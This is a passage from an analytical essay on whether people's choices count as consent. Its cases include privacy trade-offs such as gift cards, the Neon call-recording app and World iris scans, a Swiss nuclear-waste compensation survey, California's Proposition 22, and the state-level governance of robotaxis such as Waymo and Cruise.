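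The pizza explains little of the sharing, however, because 95 per cent of the students had given at least one real address without it. It changed the behaviour of about 40 of the 1,543 students who saw both questions, which is too few for a good test of whether privacy views mattered. About 38 per cent of all the students rated privacy from their peers highly. If the same share applied to the 1,543, about 590 of them would have held that view, and about 30 of those would have protected their friends without the pizza. A difference would show only if the pizza affected students who valued privacy very differently from the others.

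The two questions also differed in ways other than the pizza. The first asked for five friends so that the organisers could send the student those friends' Bitcoin addresses. The second asked for three friends to share a meal, which may have seemed a more natural reason to name them. MIT publishes students' addresses in an online directory, so the students mainly gave away a list of their friends. That list was also information about the friends, and the form included no request for their permission.

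The experiment gives better evidence about convenience. The form listed four digital wallets in random order, and some protected privacy better than others. When a wallet that worked like a bank account came first, 78 per cent of students chose it, compared with 65 per cent when it came lower on the page. When a wallet that gave no company access to students' payments came first, 28.6 per cent chose a wallet of that kind, about 13 percentage points more than when one did not. A table comparing the wallets' privacy features barely reduced this effect.

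Reassurance made students less careful. Half of them read a text about encryption software that protected only their first message to the organisers, not their later payments. These students were 3.8 percentage points more likely to link their wallet to a bank account, which makes payments easier for the government to trace. In the published version, *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026) conclude that telling people about privacy and letting them choose is unlikely to protect them.

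Athey and colleagues noted that their results could support opposite policies. If the survey answers show what the students really wanted, the law should protect them from small temptations and bad page layouts. But if their choices are the better guide, governments should not base privacy rules on the survey answers, because stating a preference in a survey requires no sacrifice.

### Two gift cards

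An earlier experiment gives reason to doubt that the choices show people's true preferences. *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) found that the value people placed on the same privacy depended on whether they already had it.

Kaspersky's *Privacy and Bad Bargains* describes an experiment in which researchers stopped shoppers at a mall outside Pittsburgh and asked them to fill in a survey as a pretext. As a reward, some shoppers got a $10 gift card that nobody would track. Others got a $12 card and were told that the researchers would monitor what they bought with it. The researchers then told each shopper about the other card and offered to swap.

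Everyone therefore chose between $10 with privacy and $12 without. If shoppers had a settled view of what their privacy was worth, about the same share of each group should have ended up with the $10 card.

| Card the shopper was given | Ended up with the $10 private card | Ended up with the $12 tracked card |
|---|---|---|
| $10, private | about 50% | about 50% |
| $12, tracked | about 10% | about 90% |

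Half of the first group refused to give up their privacy for two dollars, so they valued it at more than that. Only a tenth of the second group would pay two dollars to get it. Shoppers received their cards at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. For about 40 per cent of shoppers, then, whether privacy was worth more than two dollars depended on which card they received.

Some shoppers may simply have kept what they had because swapping was a bother. To see how far that could go, call the share who would keep any card *h*, and the share of everyone else who really preferred the private card *p*:

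holding the $10 card: h + (1 − h) × p = 0.5

holding the $12 card: (1 − h) × p = 0.1

Subtracting the second line from the first gives h = 0.4, so p = 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 17 per cent. On this account, two fifths of shoppers made no real choice, and about one in six of the rest would pay two dollars for privacy.

The other explanation is that people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Someone who swaps the private card for the tracked one loses privacy, and someone who swaps the other way loses two dollars. Cofone reports that people wanted 5.47 times as much money to make their data public as they would pay to keep it private, compared with a typical ratio of 2.92 for other goods. In the experiment, the order in which people considered the offers also affected their answers, which inertia alone would not explain.

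The default is worth a lot to a company, which can truthfully say that its customers have a choice either way. Suppose a shop has a million customers who behave like these shoppers. If it respects their privacy by default and offers them two dollars each to be tracked, half accept, and it pays $1 million to track 500,000 people. If it tracks them by default and sells privacy for two dollars, 100,000 buy it, and the shop takes in $200,000 and tracks 900,000 people.

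Websites face a similar decision when they ask for permission to use cookies, the small files that track visitors. *Designing Consent* describes a field experiment that randomly varied these requests. When the design didn't push them either way, people accepted all cookies more than half of the time. They chose an option much less often when it took extra clicks to reach. Many people closed the request without choosing anything, which left the decision to whoever had set the default.

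The default may also explain some refusals of monitoring in car insurance, since a driver who does nothing stays unmonitored. If most insurers monitored everyone and sold exemptions, far more than 15 per cent of drivers might accept monitoring, even if they liked it no more than they do now.

### Fair bargain, resignation or ignorance

Marketers often claim that consumers understand the exchange of data for discounts and want it. In *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), the communication scholar Joseph Turow and two colleagues tested that claim by surveying 1,506 American adults. Ninety-one per cent disagreed that a discount was a fair exchange for companies collecting information about them without their knowledge. The mention of knowledge made that statement easy to reject. But 58 per cent wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online and had also come to accept that they had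 little. Turow and his colleagues called this group resigned.

The survey shows that resignation was common but not that it caused any particular choice, since a resigned person might also have liked the discount. Monitored insurance is better evidence of why people choose as they do, because drivers can turn it down without losing their cover, and most do. General Motors' customers appear to have accepted much the same monitoring, but many may not have known about it. Their case is one of unexamined risk, since people cannot resign themselves to a practice they have never heard of.

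The legal scholar Daniel Solove rejects the paradox. In Cofone's summary, Solove argues that researchers confuse a general attitude with a decision about particular data in a particular setting. A shopper who lets a researcher see what she buys with one gift card has judged that this is unlikely to hurt her. She has not put a price on her medical records, and she may still want strong privacy laws. Solove's objection fits the MIT study closely, because the researchers compared students' views about tracing payments with what the students did about friends' email addresses.

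Solove's argument does not make every choice sensible, because a shopper can judge a disclosure harmless only if she has some idea of what will happen to the data. Cofone thinks that people usually lack that knowledge, and he ran an online experiment to test whether this or temptation explains privacy behaviour that looks inconsistent. Someone who knows that she gives in to small rewards against her better judgment should want to bind herself in advance so that she can't disclose, whereas someone who is unsure what will happen to her data should want the freedom to change her mind when she learns more. His participants favoured flexibility, and he concluded that uncertainty about the risk drives the behaviour.

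The test has a gap, because people who don't realise how easily a small reward tempts them would also choose flexibility, seeing no reason to bind themselves. Still, the result supports Cofone's practical proposals, such as clearer information about how companies use data and a right to have it deleted later. Both would help people who are unsure, and deletion would also help those who give in and regret it.

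Information may not be enough, however, if people avoid it. Svirsky (2025) offered participants a choice between a 50-cent bonus and no bonus, and told them that one of the two options meant giving out their Facebook profile. They could click a button to find out which one, immediately and for free. Fifty-six per cent did not click, and only 40 per cent kept their profile private. When people could see the trade directly, they were willing to give up nearly an hour's wages to protect the profile. The participants' ignorance was at least partly a choice, and it made taking the money easier.

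Other evidence suggests that people do weigh the terms when they have to look at them. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* describes an experiment in which participants produced identifiable data about their own psychology and decided whether to sell it to a randomly chosen stranger. They were less willing to sell when the stranger could profit further from the data, and some then refused to sell at all. Companies usually leave their plans for personal data to the small print.

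Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Data Privacy and Digital Demand*, combined a survey with records of the data that people had shared in return for digital services. The people who worried most about privacy authorised more sharing and also wanted the services more. Chen and colleagues argue that this demand, rather than resignation, explains the paradox. If so, many of these people were knowingly making a trade. But the causation could also run the other way, since people who use many services have more reason to worry about what the companies know. Strong demand and resignation can also go together, because someone who badly needs a service may be less able to refuse its terms.

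Together, the experiments support unexamined risk more than the other three explanations. People's choices changed with the order of a list, which card they already held and whether they had to click a button, none of which changed what the data could be used for. An informed trade should not depend on any of these. Resignation is harder to rule out, but it can't explain why so many of Svirsky's participants didn't click a free button.

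### Calls and eyes for sale

AI companies need recordings of ordinary speech to train their models, and some businesses now buy them directly from the public. In September 2025 an American app called Neon rose to near the top of the social-networking chart in Apple's US store by paying people to record their phone calls. It sold the recordings to AI companies and offered users 30 cents a minute for calls to other Neon users and up to $30 a day for other calls. Within days journalists found a security flaw that let users access other people's phone numbers, recordings and transcripts, and the founder took the service offline.

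The caller knew the price, but she could not know which companies would buy her voice or whether someone could later use it to imitate her. The discovery of the flaw also showed that the app's thousands of other users were no evidence that anyone had checked its security.

Much of the risk fell on the person at the other end of the line. Neon said that it recorded only its own user's side unless both people had the app. But a woman who asks her brother how his chemotherapy is going reveals his illness even if his side is not recorded. She earns money from a recording that puts him at risk, and he may never hear about it. An AI agent that reads a user's email exposes the people who write to that user in the same way.

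Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020) analyse a market in which an intermediary buys data from individuals and resells it. Because one person's data also helps to predict what others will do, the intermediary can pay less for it than if it described only that person.

Suppose that 100 similar people would each want $20 to reveal some fact about themselves. A company pays the first ten their full price, and from their answers it can guess the fact about any of the other 90 correctly nine times out of ten. If one of the 90 refuses to sell, her secret is safe only one time in ten. Refusing is therefore worth only $2 to her, and she should accept any offer above that.

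first ten people: 10 × $20 = $200

the other 90: 90 × $2 = $180

total paid: $380, for information that the 100 people valued at $2,000

Each of the 90 people who sold their data has made a reasonable choice, given what the company already knows, but they may all be worse off than if nobody had sold. They accepted a low price because refusing would not have protected them much, so the price doesn't show that they cared little about their privacy.

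World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, buys scans of people's irises, which reveal little about anyone else. A metal sphere called an Orb photographs a person's irises and turns the pattern into a code that the person can later use to prove online that they are human. In many countries, people have received cryptocurrency tokens for signing up. In the summer of 2023, large crowds queued in Nairobi for tokens worth about $50, several days' income for an average Kenyan, until the government suspended the scans.

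In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that the project had broken the country's data protection law by collecting iris scans without an adequate assessment of the risks to people's data, and by offering cryptocurrency to obtain their consent. The court ordered it to delete the Kenyan data within seven days, under the supervision of the data protection commissioner. Judges in such cases have to decide when a payment becomes an undue inducement, but the missing assessment matters even to people who think adults may sell what they like, because without it nobody in the queue could have compared the $50 with the risk. Unlike a gift card or an email address, an iris can't be replaced if its code leaks.

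Some economists want people to sell more of their personal data, under better rules. *Europeans should be allowed to trade personal data* (2026), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argues that large platforms now capture almost all the value of personal data while users give up control of it, and that well-designed markets would pay users and still protect their privacy. One obstacle is that people find it hard to judge what their own data is worth (Collis, Moehring and colleagues, 2022, *Information Frictions and Heterogeneity in Valuations of Personal Data*). A market would also need some way to pay, or at least ask, other people whose information is in the data, such as a brother on the other end of a call.

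## Two public votes with benefits on offer

A public vote commits everybody to the result, including those who voted no, whereas a woman who sells recordings of her phone calls exposes her brother but can't commit him to the deal. In the Swiss village of Wolfenschiessen, residents considered storing nuclear waste under a nearby mountain, with and without payment. In California, voters decided whether ride-hailing and delivery companies could keep treating their drivers as contractors, after the companies warned that rides might otherwise cost more.

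### A payment that halved support

In 1993 Nagra, the cooperative that handles Switzerland's nuclear waste, proposed Wolfenschiessen, a village of about 2,000 people, as the site for its less radioactive waste. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee interviewed 305 residents before the village voted, and published the results in 1997 as *The Cost of Price Incentives*.

Their interviewers asked people to suppose that federal experts had examined the proposal and parliament had chosen the village, and then asked whether they would accept or reject the store at a town meeting. Of the 305 people, 50.8 per cent said they would accept it. The interviewers then asked the same people again, adding that parliament would pay every resident $2,175, $4,350 or $6,525 a year, with the sum varying between interviews. Acceptance fell to 24.6 per cent and was no higher for the larger sums than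 for the smaller ones. People who refused were offered more, up to $8,700 a year, and only one of them accepted.

About 155 people accepted the store without payment and 75 accepted it with payment, so at least 80 changed from yes to no within one interview. According to *Crowding-out* (2013), a Solving for Pattern blog post about the paper, acceptance also fell in a separate survey of 206 residents, but only from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent.

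### Lost duty or added fear

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argued that many residents had said yes out of civic duty, since the waste had to go somewhere. Once money was offered, they argued, residents judged hosting the waste as a deal, and it looked like a bad one. Economists call this effect motivation crowding-out. The economist Bolle cites an older example from the sociologist Richard Titmuss, who reported in 1970 that many blood donors stopped giving once they were paid.

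Bolle contrasts this explanation with a model by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, in which people learn from the offer itself. The person offering money usually knows more about the job than the person considering it, so a generous offer suggests that something is wrong. A villager might reason that no government pays people thousands of dollars a year to live near something harmless. The benefit would then raise her perceived risk, whereas Efendic and colleagues found that reading about a technology's advantages lowered perceived risk.

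The acceptance rule from the first section shows how strong either effect would have to be. Let D be what doing her duty is worth to a resident, and m the payment. Dashes mark the values after the offer:

yes without payment: D > p × V

no with payment: D′ + m < p′ × V

together: (D − D′) + (p′ − p) × V > m

The duty she loses and the fear she gains must together outweigh the money. If fear alone outweighed it, an offer of $2,175 would have to raise her estimate of the yearly chance of death by more than one in 6,500, using the American value of $14.2 million for V. An offer of $8,700 would have to raise it by more than one in 1,600, which is more than one extra death a year in a village of 2,000. The American value is only a rough guide to Switzerland in 1993, but a change of belief that large would be easy to detect. When the interviewers asked directly, only about 6 per cent of residents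 linked higher compensation with higher risk.

That counts against the signalling explanation, but simple crowding-out has a difficulty too. If the payment had merely cancelled a sense of duty, enough money should have made up for it, but acceptance did not rise with the sum. The answers look more like those of people refusing a bribe, who would not be swayed by a bigger one. The interview may have encouraged this reaction, because everyone heard the version without payment first and may have taken the paid one as a test of whether they could be bought. Asking a random half only the paid question would have avoided the problem.

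### When the villagers voted

In 1994 the residents of Wolfenschiessen voted by about three to two to host the nuclear waste store, after the project's developers had negotiated yearly payments to the municipality. Judging by the survey, the payments should have led them to vote no, but this money went to the village rather than to each person, and the village had bargained for it.

Besides the village's consent, the project needed approval from the canton of Nidwalden, which controlled the right to build underground. In 1995 about 52 per cent of the canton's voters rejected the project. In 2002 they rejected an exploratory tunnel by a wider margin, and Nagra gave up the site.

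South Korea had failed for nearly twenty years to find a site for a similar store, and a plan to build one in Buan county led to violent protests in 2003. The government then offered 300 billion won (roughly $300 million), promised by law to keep the more dangerous spent fuel elsewhere, and invited towns to compete for the store. Four held referendums in November 2005. Gyeongju won with 89.5 per cent in favour, though critics alleged irregularities in the absentee voting. A town that applies for a payment has less reason to see it as a bribe than one that officials picked, and the promise about spent fuel also removed some of the danger.

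Surveys since the Swiss study have given mixed results that depend on the hazard. In an American survey published in 2001, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Howard Kunreuther found that benefits raised support more for a prison or a landfill than for a nuclear waste store. Wind turbines frighten people less than radiation, and Peter Groothuis and colleagues estimated in 2008 that $23 a year per household would compensate people in one North Carolina mountain county for having them in view. In Denmark, where the law required developers to compensate neighbours, researchers reported in 2020 that many residents regarded the schemes as bribery. Money seems to work better for a nuisance than for a danger that people dread, and better when people don't see it as a bribe.

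### What Californians were voting on

AB 5, a California law passed in 2019, made it much harder for companies to treat workers as independent contractors. Uber, Lyft and their rivals kept doing so, and the state sued. KQED, a public broadcaster, reported that Uber and Lyft lost an appeal on 22 October 2020 and would have to start treating drivers as employees within 30 days, unless voters passed Proposition 22 on 3 November.

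According to the California Secretary of State's official summary, *Proposition 022* (2020), a yes vote meant that companies could hire drivers as contractors, who would choose their own hours but lack employees' standard benefits and protections. A no vote meant that drivers would become employees if the courts said that AB 5 required it, and would then have those benefits and protections but less choice of hours.

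The measure also gave drivers some new benefits, including a healthcare subsidy for those who worked enough hours. It guaranteed 120 per cent of the minimum wage, but only for time spent on a trip or on the way to one. Suppose a driver is logged in for 30 hours in 2021, when the minimum wage was $14, and spends a third of them waiting:

20 hours × $16.80 = $336

$336 ÷ 30 hours = $11.20 an hour

She might earn more than the guarantee, and the measure added 30 cents a mile towards the cost of her car. Still, the guarantee could be less than the ordinary minimum wage for the same 30 hours, which few voters would guess from hearing "120 per cent".

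### Two hundred million dollars and a button

The companies raised $204 million for the yes campaign, while the unions that led the opposition raised about $16 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How Uber and Lyft persuaded California to vote their way* (2020). The Secretary of State's list of the largest contributions shows that Uber, Lyft and DoorDash each gave $47.5 million. Uber (2021) reported nearly 10 million yes votes, so the campaign raised about $20 for each one.

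Uber and Lyft threatened to leave California, or to raise prices and cut jobs, if the measure failed. They could also campaign through their apps, a channel the unions lacked. *When Customers Become Lobbyists* (Sperling, 2024) describes an advertisement in Uber's app that urged riders to vote yes and had a button to read what was "at stake". Riders also saw warnings of longer waits. For somebody trying to get home, a message in the app is harder to avoid than a television advertisement, and it costs the company almost nothing.

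The warning about fares was self-interested, but it had some basis. LAist reported that the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, which assesses ballot measures, assumed that companies would spend less on drivers' pay and benefits under the measure and so could offer cheaper rides. Part of riders' savings would therefore come from money that drivers might otherwise have received.

Six weeks before the election, a University of California, Berkeley, poll found 39 per cent of likely voters in favour and 25 per cent undecided. The measure passed with 58 per cent. If no decided voters changed sides, about three quarters of the undecided must have voted yes. Undecided voters usually vote no on ballot measures, because that is the safe choice when the consequences are unclear. Mark DiCamillo, who ran the poll, told the Los Angeles Times that this time a yes vote kept things as they were.

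### Customers as political allies

*Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2020) had already offered a theory of why companies like Uber win such fights. Political scientists traditionally explained business influence by lobbying and donations, or by politicians' fear that a company would move its investment and jobs elsewhere. Culpepper and Thelen added platform power, the idea that politicians hesitate to interfere with a service millions of people use every day because its customers are also voters. Steel monopolies never had this advantage because few voters bought steel. Electricity companies lack it too, because their customers depend on them but mostly want the state to hold prices down.

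The alliance between a company and its customers can break in two ways. Customers may discover that their interests conflict with the company's, as when Facebook's handling of personal data became a scandal in 2018. Or an event may lead people to think as citizens instead of consumers. In Denmark, unions campaigned against Uber by linking it to tax evasion, which threatened the welfare state. Their comic videos had over 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million. In the United States, Uber had presented itself as the champion of riders against taxi monopolies.

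Thelen applied the argument to Proposition 22 just before the vote, in Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California*. The companies' tactics fit it well, but the results fit it less well. If riders' dependence had carried the measure, support should have been strongest where people used the apps most. It was 70 per cent in rural counties such as Shasta and Glenn, far from the companies' main markets, and 55 per cent in Los Angeles County. In San Francisco, Uber's home city, 60 per cent voted no. The only neighborhood there to vote yes was the Marina and Pacific Heights area, with about 53 per cent in favor, according to ABC7 News' *Only 1 San Francisco neighborhood voted to support Prop 22*.

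Counties differ in many ways besides their use of Uber, so the map is not conclusive. Rural voters may have disliked labour regulation, for example. Culpepper and Thelen could also reply that San Franciscans used the apps but voted as citizens rather than as consumers. The political scientist Jason McDaniel did tell the Los Angeles Times that many of them held technology companies responsible for the city's problems. But the theory then fits a yes vote and a no vote equally well, unless researchers separately measure whether people were thinking as consumers.

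### What yes voters thought they were doing

The best evidence of motives comes from people who had already voted by mail. Capitol Weekly's *An early-voting survey of the ballot propositions* gave them two ways to describe their vote on Proposition 22. The table combines their answers with the survey's split of 52 per cent yes and 48 per cent no to show shares of everyone who recalled voting on the measure.

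| What the vote was for | Voted yes | Voted no |
|---|---|---|
| Ensuring that companies like Uber, Lyft and DoorDash could continue | 28% | 6% |
| Ensuring that their drivers could earn livable wages | 21% | 37% |
| Don't know | 4% | 4% |

Just over half of yes voters wanted the companies to continue. Some were surely thinking of their own rides and deliveries, and others of drivers' jobs or the economy in a pandemic. On this evidence, convenience explains at most about half of the yes vote.

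Another 40 per cent of yes voters said they were voting for livable wages, the no campaign's main argument. Nicole Moore, a Lyft driver who organised against the measure, said in Vice's *Prop 22 Proved That Uber's Strongest Opponents Are in Its Own Hometown* that many voters she and her colleagues called had thought a yes vote supported drivers. Paul Mitchell, who conducted the mail-voter survey, thought the yes campaign had taken over its opponents' best message.

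Confusion of this kind could have decided the result. If the same 40 per cent applied to the final tally, about 23 of the 58 points came from people voting for drivers' wages. The measure would have failed if a little over a third of them had voted no. Nobody has shown that so many were mistaken. A voter could understand the measure and still think that drivers would do better as contractors with a few benefits than as employees of companies that had threatened to cut jobs. Capitol Weekly also warned that the early voters it surveyed leaned Democratic and that many had forgotten how they voted.

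Polls taken after the election found little regret. In September 2021, 59 per cent of voters said they would vote yes again, according to Protect App-Based Drivers and Services (2022), the companies' campaign group. Uber reported in May 2021 that four in five of its California drivers were happy the measure had passed. *California App Drivers Seem Happy that Proposition 22 Passed*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, dismissed press reports of "buyer's remorse" as anecdotal. All three organisations had a stake in the measure, but the 59 per cent is close to the actual vote, so a large change of heart is unlikely. The poll is weaker evidence that voters understood the measure, because someone who still believed it raised drivers' pay would also vote for it again.

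Riders don't always support everything a company wants. Sperling reports that Lori Yue and colleagues studied Uber's appeals to its users between 2012 and 2019. The appeals helped make its service legal, but states where Uber had used them were also more likely to pass rules on insurance, vehicle inspections and driver registration. One explanation is that legislators who hear from riders start to attend to their other concerns too. But those rules protect passengers, while Proposition 22 mainly affected drivers, so riders had less reason of their own to ask for conditions.

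### What the courts left standing

Ballotpedia's *California App Based Drivers Regulations Initiative (2020)* records opponents' argument in court that the measure had "grossly deceived the voters" because nobody had told them it would stop the legislature from granting drivers collective bargaining rights. A judge ruled the measure unconstitutional in August 2021. In March 2023 an appeal court restored most of it but struck out the provision that restricted bargaining laws. In July 2024 the California Supreme Court upheld the measure on the narrower question of whether voters could take drivers out of the state's workers' compensation system.

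Voters who changed their minds about Proposition 22 would have little hope of a remedy from the legislature, which can amend it only with a seven-eighths majority. However, the appeal court's ruling left room for a law on unions, which the governor signed in October 2025.

### A payment refused and a convenience kept

The Swiss offers were far larger than what a Californian rider stood to lose. Someone who took 24 rides a year and expected each to cost $4 more would lose $96 a year, while a Swiss villager was offered at least $2,175 a year. Yet support fell when the Swiss survey offered payment, while the yes side in California gained support during a campaign that stressed what people would lose if the measure failed.

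Part of the difference may be that the villagers would have lived beside the waste themselves, while most Californian voters don't drive for Uber. The payment also drew attention to the harm, since its only purpose was to compensate for it. By contrast, customers had been taking cheap rides for years, and the receipts don't show what drivers have given up.

Refusing also had different consequences in the two cases. A villager who turned down the money was no poorer than before the interview. A rider who voted no would, according to the companies, lose something she already had, and the shoppers with gift cards showed how much harder people try to keep something than to get it. Campaigners could measure this effect by telling a random half of voters that a yes would cut fares by $4 and the other half that a no would raise them by $4.

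A robotaxi company seeking permission to enter a new city is closer to the Swiss position, because it can only offer rides that residents don't yet rely on. After a few years of service, it can threaten to withdraw them.

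## Whether use counts as consent

Unlike the villagers of Wolfenschiessen, who voted on nuclear waste, San Franciscans never voted on driverless taxis. A state commission let the companies charge for rides over the city government's objections. The companies have since cited their ridership as though it made up for the missing vote. A ride shows that the passenger wanted the trip at that price. Concluding that she, or anyone else, agreed to have the cars on the road requires several further inferences, most of them weak.

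### Who let the cars in

On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, whose five members the governor appoints, voted 3 to 1 to let Waymo and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise sell driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. The city's transport and safety agencies and many residents fought the plan, according to Reuters' *California agency approves San Francisco robotaxi expansion amid heavy opposition* (2023). The fire department had recorded dozens of cases in which the cars got in its way.

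The city also asked the commission to suspend its decision. But both companies could already carry passengers at all hours if the rides were free, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares for Autonomous Vehicle* (2023). So the vote that caused the outcry was about fares. Another state agency, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), had already let the cars onto the streets without drivers, with much less public argument.

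John Reynolds, a former lawyer for Cruise and one of the three commissioners in favour, said that the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but that he believed in the technology's potential. By his account, the commission was little better able to make that comparison than a passenger who has never seen a crash record.

Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the permit a "vote of confidence" and thanked "the communities and riders who have supported our service" (Fortune, 2023). More than 100,000 people had joined Waymo's waiting list (Local News Matters, 2023). Even if all of them lived in the city, they would have been only about one resident in eight, and signing up to try a new taxi does not imply a view about how many there should be.

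A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had the company halve its fleet. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car stopped, then pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused the company of not disclosing the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but in November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the service a month later. The California Assembly Transportation Committee later counted Cruise as the only company to have lost both its permit to carry the public and its permit to test without a driver.

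The DMV, not customers, stopped Cruise from giving rides. The woman trapped under one of its cars had not ordered a ride.

### Cities, states and Congress

Californian cities still cannot veto driverless car services. In August 2026 a staff division of the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle by letter (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes tougher rules adopted in April, which increased the state's power but not the cities'. Murga's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026) reports that transport officials in San Diego were asking for more local control in November, after a ban on Waymo's cars on California freeways and an incident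 at a trolley station.

Texas has barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017, and several other states have similar laws. These laws have a reasonable purpose, since a taxi crossing five suburbs could otherwise face five sets of rules. But residents who want to change the rules for the cars on their streets have to persuade the whole state. Texans seem to want more from the state than it first gave them. In a June 2026 poll, they supported self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies (Ardary (2026), in *Poll*).

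Elsewhere, local politicians have tried to require human safety monitors in driverless cars. Rogelberg (2026), in *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles that Minneapolis is considering requiring*, describes a proposed ordinance that would require companies to pay monitors at least the minimum wage to ride along. The council passed it, the mayor vetoed it, and in October the council failed to override the veto (FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* (2026)). Boston councillors proposed a similar rule in October 2025, along with a study of how the cars would affect drivers' jobs (Bloomberg's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025)). A Waymo spokesman said that Boston would be the first major city to ban the cars "based entirely on vibes", according to Claims Journal (2025).

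New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed in January 2026 to allow driverless services outside New York City, but withdrew the plan on 19 February. Her spokesperson told reporters that it lacked support, including in the legislature (Insurance Journal's *New York Governor Hochul Pulls Robotaxi Expansion Proposal*, 2026). Waymo had spent an estimated $1.8 million on lobbying in the state since 2019 (SiliconANGLE's *New York reverses plans to allow robotaxis in major blow to Waymo*, 2026). The company responded that it had heard from thousands of New Yorkers who had ridden in other cities and wanted the service at home (TechCrunch's *New York hits the brakes on robotaxi expansion plan*). Waymo was citing riders' support as a sign of public acceptance, but thousands of people are a small share of a state of almost 20 million.

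Opposition came from organised labour as well as from frightened pedestrians. Labour groups helped to defeat Hochul's plan, and a drivers' group with links to Uber cheered, according to Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026). In Massachusetts, the governor dropped a provision that would have legalised driverless taxis after pressure from the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 people, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*. A bill for a trial in Illinois had stalled by mid-November, and drivers there were also worried about their jobs, according to Shepherd (2026), in *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls*. Drivers have every right to defend their jobs, but a state that refuses robotaxis for that reason is not judging them unsafe.

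The SELF DRIVE Act would require each manufacturer to keep a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that its system drives safely. It would also override state laws on automated vehicles. An industry group that represents Waymo has pushed for the bill despite union opposition (Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026)). A House subcommittee advanced it in February by 12 votes to 11, after Debbie Dingell, one of its two sponsors, withdrew her support. Smart Cities Dive (2026) attributed the no votes to concerns about overriding states and about limited crash data. By June the full committee still had no agreement, although a different committee had voted 62 to 2 for national rules on driverless trucks and other commercial vehicles, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters,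 Fischer and Little, 2026).

San Francisco took its complaints to Washington after robotaxis jammed streets on 4 July (DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*). Its leaders backed a bill for national standards to keep the cars out of the way of emergency crews.

Waymo spent more than $1 million on federal lobbying between April and June 2026, over twice as much as a year earlier and close to Uber's spending, according to Ars Technica's *Waymo doubles spending on lobbying in robotaxi battle with Uber* (2026). Waymo wants a faster route to fully driverless services. Uber, which depends on human drivers, wants a gradual transition in which robotaxis work alongside them.

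### The argument from use

The idea that people can consent by using something goes back at least to John Locke, who argued in 1689 that anyone who enjoys a government's protection, even by travelling freely on the highway, tacitly consents to its laws. David Hume replied in 1748 that we might as well say that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule by staying aboard, when he could leave only by leaping into the ocean.

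Applied to robotaxis and other AI services, the argument has four premises:

- People choose the service freely.
- They know enough about its risks to choose.
- Their choices cover the people whom the service affects.
- Many such choices together amount to public authorisation.

Each premise fails in at least one case. A patient who asks a chatbot because she can't afford a doctor has little freedom to choose otherwise. Tesla's Bay Area customers in the winter of 2025–26 couldn't know enough about the risk, because the company was withholding its crash descriptions. In Wuhan, passengers' choice to ride did not cover the motorists stuck behind stalled cars. If riding amounted to public authorisation, riders should be the most likely to think so, yet they wanted communities to have a say over AI in transport as much as everyone else did.

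A defender could give up the claim about riders and rely on everyone else's silence, since most residents neither ride nor protest. The philosopher A. John Simmons argued in 1979 that silence can count as consent only if people know they are being asked for it, have a definite period in which to object, and can object easily and without serious consequences. A chairman who asks a meeting whether anyone minds starting earlier next week meets these conditions. San Francisco's public hearing in 2023 came fairly close to meeting them, but many people who attended objected. No one asks a pedestrian for consent when a robotaxi drives past her, so her silence does not show that she agrees.

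### Where a decision gets its authority

A decision is legitimate when it has rightful authority even over people who disagree with it. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. A decision has input legitimacy when it follows from what the people want, for example through a fair election. It has output legitimacy when it serves their common welfare, which is how an unelected central bank can justify its power.

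Rides give little input legitimacy, because nobody asks passengers to decide a question of public policy. They are better evidence for output legitimacy, since half a million paid trips a week show that many people are getting something they value. But Scharpf tied output legitimacy to problems that individuals and markets can't solve for themselves. A market can supply a cheap trip home, but dealing with the danger to people on the pavement takes a government, and the number of rides doesn't show how well the government has done that.

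Another principle, which the American political scientist Robert Dahl put forward in *After the Revolution?* (1970), holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that almost any decision might affect almost anyone, so the principle, taken strictly, would give everybody a vote on everything. For robotaxis, it supports both state and city control. Many people who drive or work in San Francisco live elsewhere and can't vote there, which favours a decision by the state. But San Franciscans are only about 2 per cent of Californians, and in 2023 their city had far more than 2 per cent of the state's robotaxis.

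### Danger to people who never ride

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued that everyone has a right not to have others expose them to risk, but that this right can be overridden, since otherwise nobody could drive. He held that exposing someone to risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Ordinary traffic roughly meets this condition, because motorists endanger each other and all of them benefit from being able to drive.

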